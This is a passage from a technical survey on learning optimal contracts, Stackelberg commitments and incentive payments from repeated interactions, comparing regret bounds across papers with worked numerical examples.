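The model also draws each round's type independently from the same distribution. A pupil who struggles with geometry this week will probably struggle next week, so a tutor could use this week's report to choose next week's sheet. The benchmark u* does not account for this. The assumption also fails if the mechanism affects who turns up, for example if hard geometry sheets drive away the pupils who need them most.

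Changes in the agents' types over time can affect the rate at which regret grows as well as the constant factor. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* studies agents who differ only in their cost of effort, with a principal who sees only outcomes. The best possible regret is of order √T if the hidden type never changes, and T^(2/3) if an adversary chooses the sequence of types.

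## Learning contracts when only outcomes are seen

In Wu and colleagues' model, the principal receives a report in every round, but often a principal receives none. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, a requester posts payments, a worker decides how carefully to work, and the requester sees only the finished task. The principal's contract sets a payment for each of m possible outcomes, and she has to learn from outcomes alone which contract earns her the most. The agents are myopic.

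### Why the reward jumps

Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.3 if he does not. Effort costs him 0.25, and success is worth 1 to the principal. She pays b for success and nothing for failure. He makes the effort if 0.8b − 0.25 ≥ 0.3b, which means b ≥ 0.5.

| Payment for success | Agent's choice | Principal's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effort | 0.30 |
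| 0.49 | No effort | 0.153 |
| 0.50 | Effort | 0.40 |
| 0.625 | Effort | 0.30 |

Lowering the payment from 0.50 to 0.49 costs her 0.247 a round. Only payments between 0.5 and 0.625 earn her more than paying nothing.

Simple search methods miss this range. If she starts at zero and makes small changes, a payment of 0.1 lowers her reward to 0.27, so she goes back to zero. If she tries the evenly spaced payments 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, she earns 0.30, 0.20, 0.27 and 0, so she again settles on zero and loses 0.1 in every later round.

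A finer grid solves the problem when there is only one payment to set. Rounding the best payment up to the next grid point keeps the agent working and costs the principal at most one grid step. With several payments, the principal doesn't know which way to round, because a higher payment for a mediocre result, for example, may attract the agent to an action that mostly produces mediocre results.

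### A safe direction for small changes

*The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2023) identifies a direction in which the principal can always safely change the payments. If p is the vector of payments and v is the vector of her values for the outcomes, she moves a fraction α of the way from p towards v, which gives the agent a share α of her profit.

Let q be the outcome probabilities under his old action and q′ those under his new one. He preferred the old action at the old payments and prefers the new action at the new payments. Adding these two inequalities cancels his costs and leaves

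α Σ (q′ − q)(v − p) ≥ 0,

where the sum is over outcomes. If he changes his action at all, the new one is therefore at least as profitable for her at the old payments. She loses only the share she gives away, which is at most α. In the effort example, moving 2% of the way from 0.49 towards 1 gives a payment of 0.5002, and the agent starts to work.

The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues uses a finite list of contracts, chosen so that some contract on the list always lies almost exactly in the safe direction. A sideways error of r can cost about r/α. If the step and the permitted loss are both about ε, the sideways error must therefore be no larger than about ε². This precision requires a list of about (1/ε)^(2m−1) contracts. A standard bandit algorithm, which divides its rounds among a fixed list of options, loses about the square root of T times the length of the list. The gaps between contracts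 cost up to about ε√m a round. Balancing the two losses gives a regret of

Õ(√m · T^(1−1/(2m+1))).

This bound holds for any number of actions and types, but it approaches linear growth as the number of outcomes, m, increases. The exponent is 4/5 for two outcomes and 20/21 for ten.

### One good contract among many similar ones

Zhu and colleagues prove their lower bound with problems in which one contract is slightly better than many others. A small version has two outcomes and five actions, with success probabilities of 0.500, 0.556, 0.625, 0.714 and 0.833. The actions' costs are set so that the agent moves to the next action each time the payment for success reaches a multiple of 0.1. The principal earns exactly 0.5 at payments of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and less in between.

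If the cost of the third action is 0.001 lower, the agent switches to it at a payment of 0.186 instead of 0.2, and the principal can earn 0.509 there. At payments far from this action's range, the agent behaves as before, so the principal can't learn about the change from outcomes there.

With steps of ε instead of 0.1, the principal earns about ε more from the better contract than from the rest. Neighbouring actions have success probabilities that differ by about ε, so she needs about 1/ε² rounds in the right place to notice the change. There are about 1/ε places to check, so she needs about 1/ε³ rounds in total. If T is about 1/ε³, she loses about ε in most rounds, or about T^(2/3) in total. Each further outcome multiplies the number of places by about 1/ε.

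The literature gives different exponents for this lower bound. Zhu and colleagues state it as T^(1−1/(m+2)), where m is the total number of outcomes, as already cited from *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* gives T^(1−1/(2m+1)), which has the same exponent as the upper bound.

The original figure is too high. Ai and colleagues point out that its proof uses more than m outcomes. They also find an error in the construction, which lowers the cost of one action only once. When several payments are each slightly too low for that action, the agent's losses from choosing it add up, and the single reduction may not cover them.

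With a corrected construction and a better algorithm, Ai and colleagues show that the best possible worst-case regret is of order

T^(m/(m+1)),

up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed m of at least 2. For two outcomes this is T^(2/3), whereas the formula of Zhu and colleagues would make T^(3/4) the minimum. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The table shows roughly how many rounds bring the average loss down to 0.1, ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor √m.

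| Outcomes | Upper bound of Zhu and colleagues | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10^11 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10^21 | 10^11 |

### Removing the jumps

Ai and colleagues reach this rate by searching over a different quantity, the sum of each payment and the probability of its outcome. Before adding, they subtract the smallest payment from all the payments, which leaves only m − 1 payments to choose and does not change the agent's incentives.

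In the effort example, this sum is z = b + 0.3 while the agent idles and z = b + 0.8 while he works. As b rises to 0.5, z rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and then jumps to 1.3. Holding b at 0.5 while the probability climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 fills the gap. Once the gap is filled, changing z by 0.01 changes the payment and the probability by at most 0.01 each. The principal's reward has no jumps as z changes, so an ordinary grid of about (1/ε)^(m−1) points is fine enough.

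The principal does not know the probabilities, so she finds the payment for a given z by trial. For the grid point z = 1.35, she raises b slightly after each failure and lowers it slightly after each success, in amounts that balance only when b plus the success rate is 1.35. The payment settles near 0.55, where she earns 0.36. A bandit algorithm divides the rounds among the grid points. Its loss is about √(T/ε^(m−1)), and the spacing of the grid adds a loss of εT. Choosing ε = T^(−1/(m+1)) balances the two losses and gives the optimal rate.

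The method requires the principal to see which outcome occurred, not just her profit. This is a mild requirement, since she needs to know the outcome to pay the agent. The grid still grows exponentially with the number of outcomes m, so the method is practical only when m is small.

### Finer outcomes and linear contracts

A principal can choose how finely to classify outcomes. Suppose an agent's effort brings in a new customer with probability 0.5, while a regular customer buys with probability 0.3 whether or not the agent makes an effort. The chance of a sale is then 0.8 with effort and 0.3 without, as before. If the principal can tell the two kinds of sale apart, she can pay 0.5 for a new customer and nothing for a regular one. The agent then expects 0.25, just enough to cover his effort, and she earns 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 instead of 0.40.

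But the third outcome raises the worst-case regret from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4). If the constants are 1, the regret rises by about 22,000 over a million rounds, while the better contract brings in 150,000. If she needed ten categories for the same improvement, the regret would rise by about 275,000 and the finer contract would not be worth learning.

At the other extreme, she can use a linear contract, paying the agent a fixed share of her value from every outcome. All linear contracts lie on a line towards v, so raising the share slightly never lowers her profit by much. She therefore only needs to try a grid of 1/ε shares. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gives a regret of at most 2T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3), even with infinitely many outcomes. They also prove a lower bound of order T^(2/3), even with one type of agent.

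This regret compares the principal only with the best linear contract. In the sales example, a linear contract pays the same for both kinds of customer. The best one offers a share of 0.5 and earns her 0.40. Even if she learns this contract perfectly, she earns 0.15 less per round than she could with a more detailed contract.

### When the agent has few actions

In the hard problems of Zhu and colleagues, the number of actions grows exponentially with m. They left open whether learning is easier when the agent has only a few actions. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Contracts* that it is, for an agent of one fixed type with n actions.

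For each action, the contracts under which the agent prefers it form a region with flat borders. Within a region, the principal's reward is linear in the payments, so if she knew the regions, she could find the best contract in each by linear programming. Learning the regions is difficult because she never sees which action the agent takes. The Discover-and-Cover algorithm works as follows.

1. The principal repeats one contract many times and estimates the outcome probabilities.
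2. She compares the result with her earlier estimates. If it is close to one group of estimates, she treats the action as one she has already met. If it is close to none, she records a new action, and if it is close to several, she merges them.
3. She tests the corners of a rough outline of each region. When a corner belongs to a different action, she uses binary search to find the border between them and trims the outline.
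4. If her list of actions changes, she starts the map again. This happens at most 2n times.
5. She computes the best contract on the finished map and moves it slightly towards her own values, in the safe direction.

The last step protects her against small errors in the map, as the repair to the payments does in Bollini and colleagues' method. If her estimates of the agent's incentives are off by δ, she loses about √δ. To keep her loss to ε, she therefore needs estimates accurate to about ε², which take about 1/ε⁴ rounds. The number of corners adds a factor of about m^n. If she explores for this long and then commits to the resulting contract, her regret is of order m^n · T^(4/5), apart from factors polynomial in m, n and the largest payment. With ten outcomes, m^n is 100 for two actions and 10 billion for ten actions.

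Bacchiocchi and colleagues also show that the principal must limit payments in advance. Suppose that effort in the first example also wins the agent an award with probability 0.001, and that an idle agent never wins it. Paying him 250 for the award covers his cost exactly and leaves her with 0.55. If no payment can exceed 1, she earns only about 0.40. A rarer award would require a larger payment, so no fixed number of rounds is enough to find a nearly optimal contract in every such problem. Results on contract learning therefore usually compare the principal's payoff with that of the best contract whose payments stay below some limit.

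### When more effort brings better outcomes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, allow infinitely many actions but make two assumptions about them. The first, first-order stochastic dominance, means that an action that costs the agent more is at least as likely to reach any given standard. The second, diminishing returns, means that for any mix of a lower-cost and a higher-cost action, some single available action with the same average cost works at least as well.

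For each standard, the chance of reaching it is then a curve that rises with the agent's cost c and flattens as c grows. The principal can trace this curve without seeing c. She offers a payment r for reaching the standard and nothing otherwise. Suppose the chance is √c. The agent maximises r√c − c, so he chooses c = r²/4 and reaches the standard with probability r/2. If r = 0.8, she observes a success rate of 0.4. She also knows that the slope of the curve at his choice is 1/r = 1.25, because a small increase in c there would raise his expected pay by the same amount. She can reconstruct most of the curve by repeating this for many values of r.

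The method works poorly for actions that cost almost nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which the principal computes the best contract for the curves she has learned, moves it in the safe direction and tests it. If the contract earns less than she expected, the agent must be taking an action she has not yet recorded, so she adds that action and tries again. Under the two assumptions, she repeats this only a polynomial number of times.

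With payments of at most 1, the method needs about m^11/ε^20 rounds, where m is the number of outcomes. This is polynomial in m, but ten outcomes and ε = 0.1 would still require about 10^31 rounds. Exploring first and then committing gives regret of order m^(11/21) · T^(20/21) over T rounds, which is below T only when T exceeds m^11.

An Introduction to Contract Theory lists as an open question whether the monotone likelihood ratio property also avoids the exponential lower bound. Under this property, better outcomes are always stronger evidence of costlier actions. Chen and colleagues note that the property implies stochastic dominance, so the question is in effect whether the principal can avoid the bound without assuming diminishing returns.

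### Types on a single scale

In the results for few actions and for diminishing returns, every agent has the same type. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2025) lets types differ in one number, the cost θ of a unit of effort. An action that takes c units of effort costs the agent θc. The principal knows how much effort each action takes and how likely it makes each outcome, but not how common each type is.

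They also assume that the density of types never exceeds a constant β, which smooths out the jumps by preventing types from clustering at one value. In the effort example, suppose the cost of effort is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 instead of always being 0.25. A payment b then gets effort from a share b of the agents, and the principal earns (1 − b)(0.3 + 0.5b). This curve is smooth and peaks at 0.32 when b = 0.2, so a small error in the payment now reduces her earnings only slightly.

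The algorithm divides the types into about √T narrow groups, or 1,000 groups for a million rounds. For any contract, the principal can calculate what she would earn from a typical member of each group. Her expected reward is approximately the average of these amounts, weighted by the unknown share of agents in each group. This is a linear bandit problem with √T unknown weights and a small error from the grouping. An algorithm that tolerates such errors has regret of order

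√(√T · T) = T^(3/4),

apart from factors that depend on β, n and m. Finding a contract within ε of the best takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds. The computing time is a separate problem. Bernasconi and colleagues show that even with full knowledge of the types, no algorithm can find a contract within ε of the best in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem, unless P = NP.

### Two actions and one threshold

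In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli remove the limit on the density for agents whose only choice is whether to work. The principal again knows the outcome probabilities and the units of effort. In one example, a company pays a contractor to train a classifier and sees only how accurate it is.

The sequence of types may be arbitrary, and the benchmark is the single contract that would have earned the principal the most against it. An agent of type θ works if the extra pay he expects from working, λ, is at least the cost of his extra effort. Every contract therefore sets a threshold, and only the types below it work. Among contracts with the same threshold, the principal needs only the one with the lowest expected payment, f(λ), which she can find by linear programming. Her problem is then one-dimensional, however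 many outcomes there are.

An evenly spaced grid of thresholds can still fail, because the expected payment may rise steeply with λ. Suppose that an excellent result has probability 0.1 with effort and 0 without, while a good result has probability 0.6 with effort and 0.5 without. No payment can exceed 1. The principal can reward effort most cheaply by paying for excellent results first, which costs her 0.1 in expectation when λ = 0.1. To raise λ above 0.1, she must also pay for good results, which are common even without effort. Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.15 increases her expected payment from 0.1 to 0.4.

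Poiani and colleagues therefore space the grid evenly in expected payment. With steps of 0.1 in payment, the values of λ are 0, 0.1, 0.117, 0.133 and so on, up to 0.2. Rounding the ideal λ up to the next grid point keeps every agent who would have worked and costs at most one step more. For steps of ε there are at most 1/ε + 1 contracts, and a bandit algorithm designed for arbitrary sequences has regret of order

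√(T/ε) + εT.

The choice ε = T^(−1/3) gives T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means steps of 0.01 and at most 101 contracts.

No algorithm can improve on this rate. The proof resembles the one by Zhu and colleagues, in which a slightly better contract could be in any of about 1/ε places. Here, its place depends on the distribution of types instead of the cost of an action. Even when types are drawn from a continuous distribution, the regret can be of order T^(2/3).

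### One fixed hidden type

If every agent has the same unknown type, the principal needs to find only one number, and the optimal regret falls to √T, up to logarithmic factors. In the effort example, let θ be the agent's cost of effort, whose true value is 0.25. The agent works if the payment for success is at least 2θ.

The principal first works out which types are worth paying to work. Inducing effort earns her 0.8(1 − 2θ), which is better than the 0.30 from paying nothing if θ is at most 0.3125. She tests this limit by offering a payment of 0.625. If the agent idled, she would pay nothing from then on. Since he works, she uses binary search between 0 and 0.3125:

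| Cost tested | Payment offered | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | 0.313 | Does not work |
| 0.234 | 0.469 | Does not work |
| 0.273 | 0.547 | Works |
| 0.254 | 0.508 | Works |

She sees only outcomes, so she has to infer each of these responses from repeated rounds. In general, she counts the outcomes that are more likely with effort than without and compares their frequency with the midpoint between the frequencies expected with and without effort. In the example, she concludes that the agent is working if more than 55% of the tasks succeed. After n rounds, the chance that she is wrong is at most e^(−n/8). With 111 rounds per test, this is below one in a million. Twenty-one tests take 2,331 rounds and cost her less than 600 in total.

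The search may leave her estimate slightly below the true cost, and a payment of 0.499999 would lose her 0.25 in every remaining round. She therefore adds a margin by moving the contract a fraction α towards her own values. With α = 0.001, the payment rises by about 0.0005, which makes the agent work and costs her about 400 over a million rounds. In general, a margin of α costs at most about α per round, and an error of δ still costs about δ/α per round. Choosing δ = 1/T and α = 1/√T keeps the total loss from this stage to about √T.

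Learning is hardest when effort barely changes the outcomes. If D measures the difference between the outcome probabilities with and without effort, a reliable test to tell them apart takes about 1/D² rounds. The principal loses only about D per round when the agent takes the wrong action, so she loses about 1/D per test. If D is below 1/√T, where T is the total number of rounds, she pays the agent nothing throughout instead of testing, and loses at most about √T. Otherwise she loses at most about √T per test, and the number of tests adds only a logarithmic factor to her total loss.

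This result suits a stream of similar agents who each appear once. A single agent who stays could idle so that the principal pays more later, much as the buyer in the repeated sale refuses a high price to bring later prices down. Because the search has few stages, the principal could add waiting periods like those of Wu and colleagues with little loss, but the √T guarantee of Poiani and colleagues does not cover an agent who stays.

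### How the rates compare

Most of the structured results came before the general rate of Ai and colleagues, and they may not improve on it when m is small. The exponent of Bernasconi and colleagues improves on that rate only with four or more outcomes, that of Bacchiocchi and colleagues with five or more, and that of Chen and colleagues with 21 or more.

Better feedback helps much more. Poiani and colleagues cite two results by Dütting and co-authors. If the principal sees her exact expected reward from each linear contract instead of one random outcome, her regret is only of order log log T. If she learns the agent's type after each round, her regret with general bounded contracts is of order √(mT). In the table, m is the number of outcomes, n is the number of actions, and the rates omit logarithmic factors except in the log log T row.

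| Setting | Feedback | Assumptions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| General contracts, Zhu and colleagues | Outcome | Bounded payments | At most √m · T^(1−1/(2m+1)) |
| General contracts, Ai and colleagues | Outcome | Bounded payments, fixed m | T^(m/(m+1)), optimal |
| Linear contracts, Zhu and colleagues | Outcome | Compared with the best linear contract | T^(2/3), optimal |
| Few actions, Bacchiocchi and colleagues | Outcome | One type, bounded payments | At most m^n · T^(4/5), times a polynomial factor |
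| Many actions, Chen and colleagues | Outcome | One type, stochastic dominance, diminishing returns | At most m^(11/21) · T^(20/21) |
| One-dimensional types, Bernasconi and colleagues | Outcome | Known actions, density of types at most β | At most β · T^(3/4), times a polynomial in m and n |
| Two actions, any sequence of types, Poiani and colleagues | Outcome | Known actions, one-dimensional types | T^(2/3), optimal |
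| Two actions, one fixed type, Poiani and colleagues | Outcome | Known actions | √T, optimal |
| Linear contracts, Dütting and co-authors | Exact expected reward | Compared with the best linear contract | At most log log T |
| General contracts, Dütting and co-authors | Type, after each round | Bounded payments | At most √(mT) |

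## Learning from visible actions: commitments, payments and menus

A principal who sees only outcomes has to repeat a contract many times to find out what the agent is doing. In the last section's example with one fixed hidden type, each test took 111 rounds. If she sees his action, one round is enough, because a myopic agent's choice shows which option he prefers. With visible actions, learning is fast if all agents share one type and have few options, or if the principal already knows what each type wants. But if agents of several unknown types arrive at random, she may learn almost nothing from their actions.

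### Best-response regions

In a Stackelberg game, the principal commits to a probability for each of her actions, and the agent then takes the action that is best for him. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, use an example in which she plays up or down and he plays left or right:

| Principal, agent | Principal's reward | Agent's reward |
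|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 2 | 1 |
| Up, right | 4 | 0 |
| Down, left | 1 | 0 |
| Down, right | 3 | 1 |

If both moved at once, she would play up, which is better for her whatever he does. He would play left, and she would earn 2. Commitment lets her do better. Let p be the probability that she plays up. He expects p from left and 1 − p from right, so he plays right up to p = 0.5 and left beyond it:

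```
p = 0                          0.5                          1
 |----- agent plays right ------|------ agent plays left ----|
   principal earns 3 to 3.5       principal earns 1.5 to 2
```

The two halves of the line are the best-response regions, each containing all the commitments to which a given action is the agent's best response. The principal's reward changes smoothly within each region, as 3 + p on the left and 1 + p on the right, but drops from 3.5 at the border to just over 1.5 immediately past it. Her best commitment is the border itself, where by convention the agent breaks the tie in her favour, so she has to find out where the border is.

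Binary search does this quickly. Each commitment she tries is a query, and his response shows which side of the border that commitment is on. She can also find the border exactly. Suppose his payoffs are multiples of 0.01 between 0 and 1. The border is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 200, and any two distinct fractions of this kind are at least 1/40,000 apart. After 16 queries, the remaining interval has length 1/65,536 and contains only one such fraction. In general, the number of queries is proportional to L, the number of bits needed to store a payoff.

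### Finding borders with more actions

With three actions, the principal's commitments form a triangle, and the regions are polygons inside it. With m actions, the regions are polytopes in m − 1 dimensions. Once she knows the regions, she can find the best commitment in each one by linear programming. Letchford and colleagues' method for finding the regions assumes that the agent is myopic or that a new one arrives each round.

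1. The principal tries random commitments until she has seen each of the agent's responses.
2. For each response she keeps an outline that is sure to contain its region. At first, every outline covers the whole space.
3. If two outlines overlap, she tries a commitment in the overlap. It can lie inside only one of the two regions, so she runs a binary search along the line from it to a known point in a region where the response differs. This gives her a point on a new border.
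4. She finds more points on the same border close by, until she can work out its position, and trims both outlines.

In the third step, a search between two points she already knows might fail, because a third region can lie between them and the search may then lead to a border she has already found.

If the agent has n actions, locating the borders takes about mn²L queries. The first step, finding the regions by random sampling, can take much longer. A region that fills a millionth of the space takes about a million tries to find, and the smallest region can be exponentially small in both m and L (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019, *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*).

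Peng and colleagues therefore test the corners of the outlines instead of random points. Every region is convex, so if the agent gives the same response at all corners of an outline, he gives it everywhere inside. A different response at some corner reveals a region the principal had missed. The Discover-and-Cover algorithm for contracts uses corners in a similar way. With m principal actions and n agent actions, the number of corners is at most n times the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. This bound is 105 for m = 2 and n = 5, and about 1.8 million for m = n = 10.

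They also prove that exponential growth is unavoidable when both numbers are large. In their hard game, the agent has a secret action that is very valuable to the principal. He takes it only if she puts almost all of her probability on one particular half of her m actions and plays no single action with probability much above 2/m. She therefore has to spread her probability almost evenly over that half. Each wrong guess rules out only the half she tried, and there are 184,756 possible halves with 20 actions and about 138 billion with 40.

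Games with more structure can be much easier to learn. In a security game, a defender protects some targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. His reward from a target depends only on how well she protects that target. To find out whether he would ever choose a target he has not yet attacked, she can leave all such targets unprotected. If he still attacks one he has attacked before, he will never prefer the others under the protection plans in that outline. One query replaces the search through all corners of an outline, so Peng and colleagues need only about n³L queries for n targets.

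Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, found gaps in the general method, which assumes that the agent breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm needs. Its binary search can also fail when it starts on a border, and a random starting point may lie so close to a border that the search needs exponentially many steps to separate the two. Their algorithm tests points slightly inside the corners and draws random points with a limited number of digits. It still needs only polynomially many queries when either m or n is fixed.

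### Several types with known payoffs

Now suppose a new agent arrives each round, with his type drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Each type has its own borders. In the example, let a share f of agents be of a second type that switches from right to left at p = 0.3. At p = 0.3 everyone plays right and the principal earns 3.3. At p = 0.5 the second type plays left, and she earns 3.5 − 2f. She should therefore choose p = 0.5 if f is below 10% and p = 0.3 if it is above.

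If she knows the payoffs of each type, she knows both borders and only has to learn f, which she can do without seeing types. At p = 0.4 only the second type plays left, so the share of agents who play left is f. Letchford and colleagues show how to do this for any number of types. For each type, the principal finds two commitments, one on each side of one of that type's borders, such that every other type responds to both in the same way. When she switches between them, only that type changes its response, so the share of agents who change is that type's share. Two commitments per type are enough, provided she repeats each one long enough to measure the shares.

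Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove regret bounds for this case in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. With one agent per round and K types, the principal's regret is at most of order K√T log T if she sees only actions. If she also sees types, it is of order √(min(m, K)·T), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. Seeing types therefore reduces the constant but leaves the rate at √T.

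The same paper allows several agents in each round. The principal needs to learn only her expected reward from each commitment, not how common each combination of types is. Learning those frequencies would take a very long time, since ten agents with three possible types each have 59,049 combinations. If she has two actions and sees the agents' types, her regret is still about √(2T), ignoring logarithmic factors.

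Balcan and co-authors (2015, 2025) had earlier studied a setting where one agent arrives each round and the sequence of types can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary. Personnat and colleagues summarise the regret in that work as √T times a polynomial in K. Those results also require the principal to know what every type wants.

### When the payoffs are unknown too

A defender rarely knows the preferences of every possible attacker. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows neither the payoffs of the agent types nor how common each type is. If she sees only the agents' actions, her regret can reach order 2^(2L) over about 2^(2L) rounds, where L is the number of bits used to represent each payoff, even with a small fixed number of actions and types. For 32-bit payoffs, 2^(2L) is about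 10^19.

For example, suppose there are two equally common types, and the principal earns 1 if the agent plays c and nothing if he plays a or b. Both types play c if p is between 0.4137 and 0.4138. Below this range, type 1 plays a and type 2 plays b, and above it they swap actions. At any p outside the range, she sees a half the time and b half the time, so she can't tell whether p is too low or too high. She has to check about 10,000 values of p one by one.

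If she saw types, she would know to raise p when a type 1 agent played a, and she would find the range by binary search in about 14 rounds. If she knew the payoffs, she could calculate the range without any search.

The proof by Bollini and colleagues uses about 2^(2L) games of this kind. In each game, all types take the one action that benefits the principal only if the commitment lies in a small region. The regions of different games do not overlap, and a commitment outside them produces the same responses in every game, so in the worst case the principal has to search every region.

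Their claim that sublinear regret is unattainable with actions alone is too strong for a fixed L. The principal could list every commitment that might be the corner of some region and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the list. Her regret would then grow like √T, but with a constant exponential in L. With 10-bit payoffs, 2^(2L) is about a million, which is manageable for a large online platform. With 32-bit payoffs, it is about 2 × 10^19, which makes the search infeasible.

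If the principal learns the agent's type after each round, she can achieve Õ(√T) regret without knowing any payoffs. The algorithm of Bollini and colleagues works in epochs of three steps each. The accuracy ε starts at 1/K and halves after each epoch.

1. The principal repeats one commitment for about 1/ε² rounds and counts the types. She adds to her list those that clearly have a probability of at least ε.
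2. For each new type on the list, she finds the borders of its regions with the method of Bacchiocchi and colleagues. To query a commitment, she repeats it until an agent of that type arrives, which takes about 1/ε rounds.
3. She estimates her reward from every remaining commitment and discards those that fall short of the best by more than about Kε. Only the rest are available in the next epoch.

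The first step makes the method practical when some types are rare. Letchford and colleagues had considered unknown payoffs with visible types, but their principal waits for every type to appear at every query. If one agent in a million is of some type, each query takes millions of rounds. Bollini and colleagues ignore such a type until ε is small enough for it to matter. At most K types are missing from the list, each with probability at most 3ε, so leaving them out changes any estimate by at most 3Kε.

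For small ε, an epoch lasts about 1/ε² rounds and each round adds at most about Kε regret, so the epoch adds at most about K/ε. Because ε halves from one epoch to the next, the last epoch adds the most. If ε is the value in the last epoch, the previous epoch lasted about 1/(4ε²) rounds, so 1/ε is at most about 2√T. Total regret is therefore of order √T. The theorem gives K²√T plus a term that grows only like (log T)², although this argument appears to support K√T in place of K²√T. The (log T)² term is polynomial in the other quantities when m is fixed and exponential in m otherwise, as the lower bound of Peng and colleagues requires.

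| Payoffs of each type | Principal sees | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Actions | At most K√T log T for one agent per round (Personnat and colleagues) |
| Known | Types | √(min(m, K)·T), nearly optimal (Personnat and colleagues) |
| Unknown | Types | At most about K²√T for fixed m (Bollini and colleagues) |
| Unknown | Actions | Up to order 2^(2L) in about 2^(2L) rounds (Bollini and colleagues) |

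### Paying for actions

A principal who sees the agent's action can also pay for it directly. In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) study a principal who offers a payment for one action in each round. The agent is always of the same type. He knows his own reward from each action and takes the one with the highest total of reward and payment. She sees which action he takes and what it brings her, but never his reward. For example:

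| Action | Agent's own reward | Payment needed | Principal's average reward | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

To get the agent to take an action, the principal must pay him the difference between his best reward, 0.7, and his reward from that action. She therefore keeps the sum of their rewards from the action minus 0.7. Since the 0.7 is the same for every action, her best policy is to pay for the action with the highest joint reward, which here is the third.

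The principal first finds the payment for each action by binary search. This takes log₂T rounds per action, or 60 rounds for three actions when T, the total number of rounds, is a million. She adds 1/T to each payment to avoid ties, then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on the actions, subtracting the payment from each reward. Overpaying costs her at most 2/T per round, or 2 over all T rounds. With n actions, her regret is of order √(nT log T), almost the same as if she could choose the actions herself.

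This works so well because raising the payment for an action never makes the agent switch to another. Paying slightly too much therefore costs the principal only the excess, unlike in a contract based on outcomes.

Scheid and colleagues extend the method to actions that change from round to round, with rewards that are linear in d features. The regret is of order d√T log T, close to the lower bound of d√T. They report that an earlier method by Dogan and co-authors for a fully informed agent has regret that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

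### Many types in any order

With several types, a payment aimed at one type may also attract agents of another. Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*, let types arrive in any order and show the principal only the chosen action. Their main example has three actions and two types:

| Action | Principal's reward | Type 1's reward | Type 2's reward |
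|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 + Δ |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 + Δ | 0 |

Type 1 arrives with probability 0.4, and Δ is an unknown number between 0.7 and 0.71. The principal can pay for only one action. If she pays exactly Δ for action 1, both types are indifferent. Type 1 breaks the tie by taking action 1, and type 2 stays with action 2, for which she pays nothing. For Δ = 0.7 she earns 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42 per round. If she pays less, type 1 takes action 3 and she earns at most 0.3. If she pays more, both types take action 1 and she earns less than 0.3.

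She can tell whether a payment is too low or too high, because action 1 either never occurs or always does. Binary search therefore brings her as close to Δ as she likes, but every payment other than Δ, however close, adds at least 0.116 to her regret per round. No algorithm can find an arbitrary real number exactly, so her regret grows in proportion to T.

The result depends on exact ties and on the limit to one payment. If Δ had to be 0.70 or 0.71, the principal could try both. If she could pay for two actions, she could offer Δ + 0.01 for action 1 and 0.02 for action 2. Type 1 would then strictly prefer action 1, and type 2 action 2. For Δ = 0.7 she would earn 0.404, and she could approach 0.42 by making the extra amounts smaller.

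Liu and colleagues describe two kinds of structure that make learning possible again. In one, the principal knows how each type responds to every payment but not which types will come. With K types and N actions, the regret is of order √(KT log N) or K√T, whichever is smaller, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. If she can pay for several actions at once, the regret is at most about K√T.

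In the other, responses are unknown but smooth. A change of δ in the payment changes the probabilities of the agent's choices by at most λδ in total. This is reasonable if agents have small random moods, so that a slightly larger discount on groceries persuades only a few more customers. The principal can then use a grid of payments with steps of ε for each action, which gives N/ε options. Running a bandit algorithm on them and choosing ε as in the contract problems gives a regret of

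(λN)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

which Liu and colleagues prove is the best possible rate up to logarithms. With three actions, λ = 5 and a million rounds, it is about 25,000. If she pays for all N actions at once, the grid has about (1/ε)^N points, and their bound rises to order T^((N+1)/(N+2)) for fixed λ, or T^(4/5) for three actions.

### When the agent is learning too

Scheid and colleagues assume that the agent knows his own rewards. But a patient who starts a new drug doesn't yet know how much the side effects will trouble him, and a clinic that pays him to take it sees only whether he does. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) study this case in *When the Agent Learns Too*. The agent runs his own bandit algorithm, and the principal tries to infer his average rewards from her past payments and his choices.

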